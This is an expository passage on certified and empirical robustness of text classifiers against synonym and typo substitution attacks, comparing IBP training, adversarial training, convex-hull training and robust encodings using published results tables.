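The last row is harder to explain. Fixing κ as well brought the LSTM back from 43.7% to 62.0%, which should not have happened if full-size boxes were harmful. Perhaps a small κ lets the network first learn features whose full-size bounds are very loose, so that training on the bound then starts from a bad point. Jia and colleagues don't test this. They found the reverse on an artificial task in which an LSTM had to remember the first word of a sequence until the end. Training on that task got stuck unless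 it began with 50 epochs on the ordinary loss alone. The best schedule seems to depend on the model and the task.

The trainable word-vector layer mattered more than the schedule. Jia and colleagues tried removing the layer, and separately tried drawing the boxes around the original GloVe vectors and passing those boxes through it. They could not train a convolutional network to more than 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set either way, which is hardly better than always giving the same answer.

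Certifiably robust training also tends to narrow the box around a word and its neighbours. The box's average width, relative to how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary, was smaller than with the GloVe vectors for 78.2% of the words that have neighbours. After standard training the figure was 54.5%, so most of the narrowing comes from the objective, not the extra layer.

### Words without substitutes

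A word without substitutes has a box of zero width, so its contribution at the input is exact under IBP. Training on the bound therefore favours networks that rely on such words. Suppose the review in the example also contained a director's surname, with no substitutes and the vector (1, 0). Then s₁ would lie in [2, 4], s₂ − s₁ could no longer exceed 0, and the lower limit on the score would rise from −0.5 to 1.5. A network could get more reviews certified by learning which names tend to appear in favourable ones.

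Certificates obtained this way would be genuine, but an attacker with a different list of synonyms could still replace words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary. Jia and colleagues don't consider the approach a valid robustness strategy in general, so they delete those words.

The deletion closes only part of the loophole. Nearly half the words in the vocabulary have no neighbours, so the attacker can't change these either, and the objective favours them in the same way. Some of this is desirable, since a word with no near-synonym is a more dependable clue than one with eight. But certified accuracy doesn't show whether a network has learned to treat "great" and "grand" alike or to ignore both.

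### Why a loose bound can train better than a tight one

On images, linear relaxation is usually worse for training than IBP, even though it usually gives tighter bounds. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network with five different bounds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers measured tightness separately by applying each bound to a single network trained in the standard way and recording how many images the bound certified as the permitted change grew.

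| Bound used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Jumps | Highly sensitive | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | no | no | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | yes | no | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | yes | yes | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | no | yes | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | yes | yes | 70.2% |

Across six combinations of dataset and network, IBP came first in five, and CROWN-IBP beat it by 0.7 points in the sixth.

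HBox is provably tighter than IBP, but training with it produced a worse network. A provably tighter bound certifies every input that the looser one certifies, on any network, so a perfect optimiser would reach at least as high a certified accuracy with it, as Jovanović and colleagues prove. Gradient descent must therefore have found worse parameters with HBox. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the two properties in the middle columns of the table.

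A tiny change in a weight can make some bounds jump. Take a network that receives an input x between −1 and 1, adds a weight w, applies ReLU and adds 1. For w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1, and IBP finds this value. CROWN bounds ReLU from below by a straight line, which is either zero or the ReLU's input, depending on whether the input's interval extends further below or above zero. When w is at most 0, CROWN uses zero, and the bound is 1. Once w is slightly above 0, CROWN uses the ReLU's input instead, and the bound drops to w, which is close to 0. The gradient on one side of the jump doesn't reflect the bound on the other side, so gradient descent can cross the jump and fail to recover.

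Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by δ along the gradient and derive the bound as a function of δ. For IBP, this function is piecewise linear. For CROWN and DeepZ, it is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. With three affine layers of width 100, the upper limit on the degree is 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. The actual degree may be lower, but measurements during training showed that DeepZ was highly sensitive from an early stage.

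When Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU, certified accuracy fell from 85.4% with almost no widening to 80.0% when they moved each limit by 1 and 13.4% when they moved it by 5, so looseness is not an advantage in itself. They also built versions with artificial jumps, all at least as tight as the smoothly widened one. With a widening of at most 1, a version with few jumps reached 81.8%, better than the smooth version, while one with very many jumps reached only 57.0%. These experiments give better evidence than comparing existing bounds, which differ in several ways at once. They also suggest that a few jumps are tolerable if they make the bound tighter.

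A smooth objective explains why gradient descent makes progress with IBP, but the certificates still depend on IBP being reasonably tight for the trained network. Mao and colleagues show that training produces this tightness. They define tightness as the width of an output's true range divided by the width that IBP computes, so a value of 1 means that IBP is exact. For a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units and random weights, the ratio of the expected widths is about 0.056, so IBP's intervals are about eighteen times too wide. They prove that for linear networks, under some technical conditions, tightness does not decrease when a small step reduces the extra loss caused by the input box.

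Their measurements on ordinary ReLU networks agree. IBP training largely removed the imprecision that makes IBP nearly useless on networks trained without it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a four-layer network had a tightness of 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after IBP training, with pixel changes of up to 2/255 of the full range. With changes of up to 8/255, its tightness after IBP training was 0.977.

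This tightness restricts the network's weights. IBP is exact for a linear network only if all the paths from an input to an output have the same sign. The overall effect of a two-layer linear network with d inputs and d outputs is a table of d² numbers, one for each pair of input and output. Mao and colleagues show that if IBP is exact and no weight is zero, training can freely choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of these numbers, or 199 out of 10,000 when d = 100. A network under such constraints can represent far fewer patterns. At the smaller pixel change, accuracy on unaltered photographs was 63.0% after IBP training and 81.2% after adversarial training.

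Something similar may be happening in text. Jia and colleagues' robustly trained convolutional network labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, even without substitutions, and making it deeper or wider did not help. They suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help. Mao and colleagues found that wider image networks usually did better under IBP training, but the gains were small. Doubling the width raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.9% to 56.2% at the smaller pixel change.

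### Mixing the bound with attacks

Many networks don't need high tightness. SABR, an image method that Mao and colleagues tested, runs an attack and then computes IBP bounds only for a small box around the input that the attack found. At the smaller pixel change, its tightness was just 0.182, yet it certified 57.7% of the photographs, compared with 51.3% for IBP training, and its clean accuracy was 12.6 points higher. At the larger pixel change, the two methods had almost the same certified accuracy.

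The training loss is no longer an upper bound on the robust loss, because the small box leaves out most of the permitted inputs. The certificates remain sound, since a separate verifier computes them after training for the full set of inputs. But IBP alone is often too loose to certify these networks, so researchers use much slower verifiers that may take minutes per image. The training also requires an attack at every step. An attack on images can use the gradient to adjust the pixels, but Jia and colleagues judged a search over word substitutions too slow to repeat throughout training.

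*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) develops these mixtures further, again only on images. It starts from a loss that blends the label scores on an attacked image with their IBP limits. A parameter α moves the loss continuously from adversarial training at 0 to pure IBP training at 1. The paper adds a term that pushes the network's last hidden layer towards that of a "teacher", a second network of the same design trained adversarially. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller pixel change, this raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. With the larger change, certified accuracy stayed almost the same.

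On the first 500 test images, the verifier certified 1.2% of the teacher's predictions and 64.4% of the student's. A student can therefore learn useful features from a teacher without inheriting its loose bounds, as long as the student's own loss includes IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) separates distillation from IBP more strictly. The student learns to match the teacher's label probabilities on attacked images, and the IBP term doesn't involve the teacher. In a common set-up, this gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than matching hidden layers.

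It is less certain how much of the reported progress comes from better methods. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, point out that every method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and that most studies report results for only one choice of settings. They used an automatic search to try 300 configurations of each method on each image benchmark, then compared the best trade-offs it found. Older methods did much better than their published results. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy over the best earlier figures at the smaller pixel change. At the larger change, plain IBP was among the best methods when clean accuracy is the priority.

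In many image studies, researchers also choose their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues mostly did the same to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set, every resulting trade-off was worse. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem in their text experiments by tuning on development texts.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to about whether training needs to shift gradually from the ordinary loss to the bound. Kaulen and colleagues report that this gradual shift, which later image work had largely abandoned, was crucial for IBP and CROWN-IBP, while a fixed κ did no harm in the film-review experiments. But their search over training settings for image models also varied the final weight of the ordinary loss, and IBP often did best when that weight stayed higher than usual. Jia and colleagues kept the ordinary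 loss until the end of training, with a weight of 0.2 for reviews and 0.5 for sentence pairs.

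## What did the trained models guarantee on sentiment and entailment?

In 2019, Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the IBP bound and proved it correct on every allowed rewording of 742 out of 1,000 film reviews. When they trained the same architecture in the standard way, they could prove this for one review out of 1,000.

The five models tested were all small. For film reviews, the bag-of-words model uses a feed-forward network with 100 hidden units. The other two film-review models, a convolutional network and an LSTM that reads the review in both directions, process the word vectors and then average the results over all positions. For sentence pairs, the bag-of-words model adds up the word vectors of the premise and the hypothesis separately, joins the two sums and passes them through a three-layer network. The decomposable attention model does the same after using attention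 to combine each word's vector with those of related words in the other sentence. Through attention, a change to the hypothesis also affects the premise's vectors, even though the attacker can't edit the premise directly.

Jia and colleagues trained each design in three ways: on the ordinary loss, on the mixture of that loss and the IBP bound, and with data augmentation. For augmentation, they added four copies of every training text, each with randomly chosen substitutes, and minimised the ordinary loss.

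The sentence-pair results cover all 9,824 labelled test pairs. The film-review results cover a random sample of 1,000 reviews, because the genetic attack is slow on long texts. At the reported speed, attacking all 25,000 test reviews would have taken more than three days per network. Each cell below gives attack accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Model | Standard training | Data augmentation | Certifiably robust training |
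|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| Reviews, convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| Reviews, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| Sentence pairs, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| Sentence pairs, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

The web abstract of the paper by Jia and colleagues gives accuracy under attack on film reviews as 12% for standard training and 41% for augmentation. The abstract printed in the paper gives 8% and 35%, which match the paper's tables.

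### What the two numbers settle

The robustly trained convolutional network misclassified 250 of the 1,000 reviews, either as written or under attack, and IBP certified 742. The other 8 are undecided, so the network's robust accuracy on this sample is between 74.2% and 75.0%. A better attack or verifier could only narrow this 0.8-point gap. The widest gap for any robustly trained model is 2.3 points.

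So on these networks the attack missed few errors and IBP failed to certify few robust texts. The intervals may still be wider than necessary. A review whose lowest possible score is 3 is certified even if IBP computes a lower bound of 0.1, so a small gap shows only that the intervals are tight enough to certify robust texts.

After augmentation, the convolutional network withstood the attack on 352 reviews and was certified robust on 3, so its robust accuracy is between 0.3% and 35.2%. On sentence pairs, augmentation raised the attention model's accuracy under attack by 30.5 points but left its certified accuracy unchanged at 1.4%. Much of that improvement is probably real, since the attack is less likely to miss an error when the hypothesis is short, but IBP detected none of it. Low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks robustness if it wasn't trained for IBP.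 Exhaustive search could measure robustness exactly for many sentence pairs, since an eight-word hypothesis with at most nine choices per word has at most 9⁸ versions (about 43 million), and usually far fewer.

In every row of the table, certified accuracy after robust training is higher than attack accuracy after augmentation. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and attack accuracy is an upper bound, so robust training is ahead whatever the true values are. The margin is at least 30 points for film reviews but only 1.6 points for the attention model on sentence pairs.

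A classifier that always gave the same label would have a robust accuracy of about 50% on film reviews and about a third on sentence pairs. On reviews, all the standard and augmented networks score below 50% under attack. The robustly trained networks score higher, although the LSTM's 63.0% is not far above 50%.

Jia and colleagues suggest that the LSTM does worse because its long chain of computations amplifies any looseness in the bounds. The gap of 1.7 points means that the trained LSTM loses few certificates to loose bounds. If loose bounds are the cause, they must have hurt the LSTM during training, when they would have pushed it to stop using useful features.

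An LSTM trained with IBP can keep information, at least over short distances. In the artificial memory task, the label depended on whether a sequence's first and last words matched, and the attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After training on 4,000 sequences of 3 to 10 words, an LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 new ones. A film review can be hundreds of words long, and its sentiment rarely depends on two words at known positions.

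### Why augmentation does better on short sentences

Under attack, the models trained with data augmentation were 3 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the robustly trained ones on sentence pairs, and 32 to 40 points less accurate on reviews.

Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to length, because a long review has more words for the attacker to change. A hypothesis with three replaceable words and four choices for each has 64 versions, and four random copies can cover about 6% of them. The median review has 10³¹ versions, as many as a text with about 51 replaceable words and four choices for each. Four random copies cover practically none of these, so they almost certainly miss the most damaging one.

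Coverage can't be the whole explanation, since a network also generalises from the copies it has seen. But random copies of a long text are also much milder than an attack. Suppose each of n replaceable words moves the score up or down by the same amount a. In a random copy most of these shifts cancel, and the typical total is about a√n. An attacker picks the harmful direction every time and gets a total of an:

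| Replaceable words | Typical random shift | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2a | 4a |
| 100 | 10a | 100a |

With four replaceable words, a network is safe if it tolerates twice the typical random shift. With 100, it would have to tolerate ten times the typical shift, and training on the augmented data doesn't require that. This explanation assumes that all words have equal effects, which isn't true of real words, and Jia and colleagues don't test it. But it fits their finding that augmentation fails to prevent errors that need many changed words.

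Jia and colleagues trained some convolutional networks with 1 to 64 random copies of each review and others on the IBP bound, with its weight κ between 0.01 and 1. They then compared clean and attack accuracy on 1,000 development reviews. Augmentation improved attack accuracy somewhat but never made it high, however many copies they used. Training on the bound gave much higher attack accuracy but reduced clean accuracy somewhat. They used attack accuracy for this comparison because IBP bounds can be loose on the augmented networks and would have understated their robustness.

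### The price in clean accuracy

Robust training gave lower accuracy on unaltered text than standard training. Accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on film reviews, and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words model on sentence pairs.

Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often someone attacks. If a share p of the reviews has gone through the genetic attack and the rest are unaltered, the two convolutional networks have these accuracies, in percent:

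standard: 89 (1 − p) + 7.9 p

robust: 81 (1 − p) + 75.0 p

The two networks perform equally well when about one review in nine (p ≈ 0.11) comes from an attacker this capable. The robust network is the better choice above that share, or if an error on an attacked review does much more harm than an ordinary error. A site that sorts its own archive of old reviews has little reason to accept the loss in accuracy.

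The lower clean accuracy also limits what robust training can guarantee, since a review that the network mislabels in its original wording can't count as robust. The robust convolutional network fails on roughly 25 reviews in a hundred. It gets about 19 of these wrong before any rewording, and rewording accounts for only about 6. For the standard network, rewording accounts for about 81 of 92 failures. A better defence against substitutions could therefore add only a few points to the robust network's 74.2% unless it also improved clean accuracy. Later methods have raised that figure.

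The robust network underfits, meaning it does poorly even on the reviews it was trained on, so memorising them doesn't explain its errors on unaltered text. Its accuracy on the training reviews is 86%, lower than the standard network's 89% on test reviews, and a larger network did no better. Jia and colleagues consider whether the substitutions act as noise that makes the training reviews harder to fit, but point out that a large enough network should still be able to fit them.

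Robust training similarly lowered the clean accuracy of image classifiers at the time. Jia and colleagues cite a leading robust network for CIFAR-10 with 85% clean accuracy, while comparable networks with standard training exceeded 96%. They describe combining provable robustness with the best clean accuracy as an open problem.

### The errors that remain

Jia and colleagues also looked at the development reviews that each convolutional network labelled correctly as written but mislabelled after the attack. Before the attack, the standard network had given the correct label a probability above 70% in 92% of such cases, the augmented network in 87%, and the robust network in 14%.

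Against the standard network, the attack sometimes succeeded by changing one or two words but often had to change many more. Jia and colleagues were surprised that, against the robust network, it nearly always either succeeded with a couple of changes or failed.

The two findings probably have the same cause. Let s be a positive review's original score, and D the largest fall in that score from allowed substitutions. The attack can succeed only if D is at least s. In a standard network D is large because many small effects add up, so changing enough words flips even a confident prediction. Training on the bound makes D small. Only reviews with scores close to zero then remain vulnerable, and changing the one or two most damaging words is enough to flip them. A probability of 70% corresponds to a score of only about 0.85, so most of the robust network's errors were on reviews that started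 very near the boundary between the labels.

In the randomly chosen examples in the paper's appendix, the standard network's confidence before the attack was above 90% in eight of ten cases, while the robust network's was above 70% in only one of ten. The standard network was 100.0% confident that a short, enthusiastic review of a Jim Carrey film was positive, and the attack changed 16 words to reverse its answer. The robust network was 65.2% confident in its answer on a favourable review of a historical drama, which flipped when "ghastly" replaced "hideous". It was 54.8% confident on a negative review of a film about Mars, where the answer flipped when "weirdest" replaced "silliest".

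Low-confidence errors are easier to manage because a developer could send every review with a confidence below 70% to a person. This rule would catch most of the robust network's errors of this kind and few of the standard network's. It would also create unnecessary work, because many reviews near the boundary have correct and stable labels. Jia and colleagues don't report how many reviews the rule would send to a person.

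### What one certificate says

A certificate proves that a particular network with fixed parameters gives a particular review the correct label under every combination of the listed substitutes. This guarantee has no margin of statistical error. Even a highly skilled attacker who knows every parameter and has unlimited time can't find a combination from those lists that makes the network mislabel the review.

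Each certificate is a proof about one review, so a new review needs its own calculation. The network was certified on 742 of the 1,000 reviews, and that 74.2% is an estimate of how often it would be certified on other reviews from the same source. With a random sample of 1,000, the 95% margin of error is about 2.7 points either way. For the 72.7% on sentence pairs, which comes from a much larger sample, it is about 0.9 points.

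By Jia and colleagues' timings, IBP takes about 5 milliseconds per review and the attack takes at least 11 seconds, so a website could run IBP on every review as it arrives. An interval entirely above zero would show that no combination of the listed substitutions can change the answer from "positive". The answer could still be wrong, because nobody would yet know the review's correct label.

A certificate doesn't cover wordings outside the lists, and it doesn't show that a person would still read every listed version as positive. On sentence pairs, one substitution can change the correct label. A certificate also doesn't show that the network understood the review, since a program that answers "positive" to everything would earn one on every positive review. Jia (2020), in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, calls robustness to word substitutions necessary for systematic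 understanding of language but clearly not sufficient.

A missing certificate was a more reliable sign of a real failure for the robust convolutional network than for the standard one. The robust network had no certificate on 258 reviews, and the attack caused errors on 250 of them. The standard network had no certificate on 999 reviews, and the attack caused errors on 921. For the other 78, neither the certificate calculation nor the attack shows whether a harmful combination of substitutions exists.

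## Can training on attacks or sampled substitutions do as well?

Adversarial training uses an attack where certifiably robust training uses a bound. At each step an attack looks for the most damaging variant of a training text, and the network learns from that variant as well as from the original. The attack only ever finds texts inside the perturbation set, so

loss on the attack's text ≤ robust loss ≤ IBP bound

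Lowering the right-hand side forces the robust loss down, but lowering the left-hand side may not, because the attack may have missed a text with a higher loss. Measuring how much this matters requires perturbation sets small enough to check in full.

### Checking every variant

Huang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks in four ways on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of single sentences from film reviews, and AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. For adversarial training, they used HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradient to estimate which replacements would raise the loss most. For data augmentation, they drew a random variant of the text instead. Both methods gave the altered and original text equal weight.

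Each cell below gives, in percent, clean accuracy, accuracy under HotFlip, and exact robust accuracy for that budget, which is the share of examples for which the model classifies every variant correctly.

| Training | SST, up to 3 typos | AG News, up to 2 typos | SST, up to 3 synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8 / 36.5 / 10.3 | 89.5 / 75.4 / 65.1 | 84.8 / 71.3 / 69.8 |
| Data augmentation | 79.8 / 37.8 / 13.7 | 88.4 / 77.5 / 72.0 | 85.4 / 72.7 / 71.6 |
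| Adversarial | 79.0 / 74.9 / 25.8 | 90.5 / 85.5 / 81.6 | 85.0 / 76.8 / 74.6 |
| IBP | 74.2 / 73.1 / 73.1 | 87.6 / 87.1 / 87.1 | 81.7 / 77.2 / 76.5 |

On SST typos, adversarial training scores slightly higher than IBP training under HotFlip. The exhaustive check lowers the adversarial training score from 74.9% to 25.8% and does not change the IBP score. So about two-thirds of the sentences that the adversarially trained network classified correctly under HotFlip had some variant that it got wrong. Compared with standard training, adversarial training raised accuracy by 38.4 points under HotFlip but raised robust accuracy by only 15.5. Much of what the network learned seems to have been specific to the variants HotFlip tends to find.

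With synonyms, the gap between the two methods nearly disappears. The checked figures are 74.6% and 76.5%, a difference of about 35 sentences in a test set of 1,821. Adversarial training is arguably the better choice for this task because it keeps 3.3 points more clean accuracy, and a developer could still prove robustness by testing all the variants of each sentence.

The main reason for the difference is probably the number of variants, which reaches 1,436,026 for typos and 5,136 for synonyms. It can't be the only reason, because AG News texts have up to 260,282 variants, far more than in the synonym task, and adversarial training loses only 3.9 points there when every variant is counted. AG News articles are longer, so two typos change a smaller part of the text, and fewer variants may cause errors as a result.

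Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, ran exhaustive checks on the same two collections with a wider range of edits. One SST test allowed one inserted character and one replaced character. A network trained on HotFlip's variants scored 70.4% under HotFlip but 33.4% when they checked every allowed variant. Accuracy under HotFlip also overstated robustness to word-level edits. With up to two synonym substitutions, two deleted function words and two duplicated words, the network scored 69.0% under HotFlip and 51.0% under the exhaustive check.

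Their results for IBP are mixed, though. With one character replaced and two adjacent characters swapped, training on interval bounds alone gave 47.0% robust accuracy on SST, against 34.8% for HotFlip training. But clean accuracy fell from 77.0% to 58.8%, not far above guessing. Zhang and colleagues got better results from a hybrid that searches over edits such as insertions and uses intervals for replacements. On the insertion test, it reached 55.2% robust accuracy and 71.6% clean accuracy. The hybrid's training loss can be higher or lower than the robust loss, so the guarantee comes from the exhaustive check afterwards.

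That check soon becomes impossible. By their count, a 300-character text has more than 20 billion variants with up to four deletions and one replacement. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, avoid checking every variant by bounding how far a single character edit can reduce the correct label's lead over the others. Dividing the lead by that bound gives a number of edits that cannot change the prediction. On AG News they certified 38.80% of texts against any one insertion, deletion or replacement, and 13.93% against any two. These proofs cover any character at any position, a much larger set than keyboard typos, so the figures aren't comparable with Huang and colleagues' 87.1%.

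### Attacks that move between words

On film reviews, searching over words at every training step would be too slow. *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* by Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) makes the search fast by letting the attack use points that aren't words. At each position, the attack may pick any weighted average of the allowed word vectors:

v = Σ wⱼ φ(sⱼ), with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ wⱼ = 1

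Here s₁, s₂, … are the words in the substitution set. The points v form the convex hull of the substitutes, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The hull always fits inside the box that IBP uses. In the "great film" example, the lowest score over the boxes was 0.5, while the lowest over the two hulls is 2.5, which equals the minimum over the six real texts.

Because the weights vary continuously, the attack can follow the gradient, and Dong and colleagues run ten such steps per training text. The steps adjust the weights to change the predicted label probabilities as much as possible, while a penalty on evenly spread weights pushes the result towards actual words. The network is then trained to label the original text correctly and to give the altered version similar probabilities.

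They tested the result with the genetic attack and with PWWS, which ranks words by their influence on the prediction and replaces them greedily. The cells give percent accuracy on clean text, under the genetic attack and under PWWS.

| Model | IBP training | Convex-hull training |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, convolutional | 81.0 / 75.0 / 69.5 | 81.7 / 78.2 / 76.2 |
| Reviews, LSTM | 76.8 / 64.7 / 59.6 | 82.5 / 79.0 / 77.1 |
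| Sentence pairs, bag of words | 79.4 / 75.0 / 72.1 | 77.2 / 76.3 / 75.1 |
| Sentence pairs, attention | 77.1 / 73.7 / 67.9 | 76.3 / 74.5 / 72.8 |

Convex-hull training gives higher accuracy under attack in every comparison. The improvement is largest for the LSTM, the model for which IBP training worked least well. On reviews, convex-hull training doesn't reduce clean accuracy relative to IBP.

PWWS reduces the IBP-trained convolutional network's accuracy to 69.5%, below the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues had certified. This is possible because Dong and colleagues ran PWWS without the language-model filter, which let it use substitutes that those certificates didn't cover.

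None of the convex-hull figures is a guarantee. If the attack always found the highest loss in the hull, that loss would bound the robust loss from above, because the hull contains every real substitute. But ten gradient steps may stop at a lower local maximum. The LSTM's robust accuracy is therefore at most 79.0%, with no reported lower limit, while that of the IBP-trained convolutional network is at least 74.2%. Nobody has shown that the LSTM is the more robust of the two, but it may well be, and it's reassuring that two quite different attacks give it similar scores.

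Dong and colleagues' experiments show that testing against only one attack can be misleading. Without the penalty on spread-out weights, the convolutional network scored 75.1% under the genetic attack, level with IBP training, but 61.6% under PWWS. PWWS's larger choice of words may explain some of that drop, but with the penalty the two scores were much closer, at 78.2% and 75.7%.

Because convex-hull training needs only gradients, it also works on large models. Dong and colleagues applied it to BERT, a much deeper network already trained on large amounts of general text. After standard training on film reviews, BERT had 92.2% clean accuracy and 16.4% accuracy under the genetic attack. Convex-hull training lowered clean accuracy to 77.5% and raised accuracy under attack to 70.2%, both lower than the small LSTM's.

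A later variant, *Less is More* (2023), shifts the weights towards substitutes that make the text's words or short phrases rarer, instead of following the gradient. Because it does not use the network's loss to choose the direction, it depends even more on a guess about which substitutions do damage.

Much of the robustness from convex-hull training seems to come from the word vectors. Dong and colleagues froze the word vectors from a model trained this way and trained a new LSTM on them in the standard way. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM using the usual GloVe vectors. If moving synonyms closer together helps this much, giving them identical vectors might help too.

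### Giving synonyms the same representation

If all linked synonyms share one representation, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, with no need for bounds or attacks. The drawback is that this groups 19,122 words of Jia and colleagues' vocabulary into a single class, including both "good" and "terrible".

This crude method works better than one might expect. Dong and colleagues report 71.3% accuracy on film reviews, both clean and robust. That is above the certified accuracy of Jia and colleagues' IBP-trained LSTM (63.0%) and bag-of-words model (68.9%), and only 2.9 points below that of the convolutional network. The classifier cannot distinguish "good" from "terrible", so it has to rely on words outside the giant class, most of which have no substitutes. The method is a useful baseline because it shows that a network can reach a certified accuracy in the low seventies without learning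 what synonyms mean.

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) limits the merging. It goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the rarest and gives each word without a code the code of its closest synonym that has one. If no synonym has a code, the word becomes its own code, and any synonyms still without a code receive the same one. A maximum distance and a maximum number of synonyms per word restrict the merging further. As Goyal and colleagues note, the encoder sits in front of the classifier and needs no extra training data. But two neighbouring words can get different codes, and swapping one for the other then changes the classifier's input, so robustness is no longer guaranteed automatically.

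In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) found a way to limit merging and still compute robust accuracy exactly, for typos rather than synonyms. Their attacker may make one typo in every word, by inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters, but can't change the word's first or last character. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants.

Two words are linked if they share a possible typo. "At" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" in turn links "at" to "about". Merging whole chains would make "at" and "about" indistinguishable, although they share no typo themselves. Jones and colleagues instead start with every word in its own class and keep merging the pair of classes that most improves a weighted sum of two scores:

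- stability, which is higher when the typos of common words lead to few different codes
- fidelity, which falls when frequent words have to share a code

They can then give "at" and "about" different codes, but as a result, typos of the rare word "abet" may map to more than one code.

A sentence may therefore have several encodings, but usually not many. 66% of SST sentences have only one, whatever typos the attacker makes. The program runs the classifier on each possible encoding, and the classifier is robust on the sentence if all the answers are correct. This works with any classifier, including BERT. The table gives clean accuracy and then exact robust accuracy, in percent. For plain BERT, the second number is instead accuracy under an attack. MNLI is a collection of premise and hypothesis pairs similar to SNLI.

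| System | Average of six tasks | SST | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 / 6.6 | 93.8 / 8.7 | 84.6 / 0.7 |
| BERT, whole chains merged | 72.7 / 70.0 | 80.6 / 80.1 | 65.7 / 61.4 |
| BERT, limited merging | 76.1 / 71.3 | 83.1 / 80.7 | 69.1 / 62.8 |

Limited merging lowers clean accuracy by 10.1 points on average and by 15.5 on MNLI, the largest loss among the six tasks. The large loss on MNLI is consistent with the task, in which a single word often decides the label. Compared with merging whole chains, limited merging improves clean accuracy by 3.4 points on average but robust accuracy by only 1.3, because some sentences now have encodings that the classifier gets wrong.

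Jones and colleagues compare their 80.7% on SST with a robust accuracy of 74.9% for Huang and colleagues' certified training. But 74.9% is the score of adversarial training under HotFlip, and the robust accuracy of their IBP-trained network was 73.1%. The attackers also differ, since Huang and colleagues allow at most three typos but let them change a word's first letter, as when "your" becomes "tour".

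Jones and colleagues say that their framework extends easily to synonyms, but they don't test this. Long texts could be an obstacle. A film review with 30 words whose substitutes fell into two classes each would have 2³⁰ encodings, about a billion, which would again be too many to run the classifier on.

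## What happens to the bounds in deeper models?

Jones and colleagues could certify BERT against typos because their encoder left only a few versions of each sentence to test. When synonyms keep separate word vectors, there are too many versions to test, so a certificate requires an interval that bounds each number the network computes. If an interval is too wide in an early layer, the intervals in later layers will be too wide as well.

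Even small networks may show the effect: Jia and colleagues' LSTM was certified on fewer film reviews (63.0%) than their convolutional network (74.2%).

### How the intervals widen

Take a network that stores two numbers, a and b, each somewhere in [−1, 1]. Suppose every layer rotates the point (a, b) by 45 degrees:

(a, b) → ( (a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2 )

After two layers the network holds (−b, a), so both numbers are still in [−1, 1]. IBP correctly finds limits of ±√2 after the first layer. For the second, it treats the two intermediate numbers as unrelated, although both come from the same a and b, and it gets ±2. Its limits grow by a factor of √2 with every layer:

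| Layers | True limits | IBP limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±1 | ±2 |
| 4 | ±1 | ±4 |
| 10 | ±1 | ±32 |
| 20 | ±1 | ±1,024 |

An LSTM repeats the same step for every word, so its bounds can loosen in this way 200 times over a 200-word review. Its gates loosen the bounds further. At each word, the LSTM multiplies its old memory by one gate and some new content by another, then adds the results. The word affects both gates and the new content at once, but IBP bounds them separately. The gates always stay between 0 and 1, and the LSTM's outputs between −1 and 1. When the intervals become very wide, they fill those ranges and give no information about the text.

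Training can prevent this on short sequences. The toy LSTM that had to remember the first word of its input reached 100% certified accuracy on sequences of up to ten words.

Attention widens intervals through multiplication. If two numbers each lie in [0.9, 1.1], their product lies in [0.81, 1.21], an interval twice as wide. The softmax step can loosen the bounds even more, because IBP doesn't require the weights to sum to 1. In a text of 32 words whose attention scores all lie in [−3, 3], each weight taken separately can be as high as 0.93, so the next step allows the weights to total almost 30.

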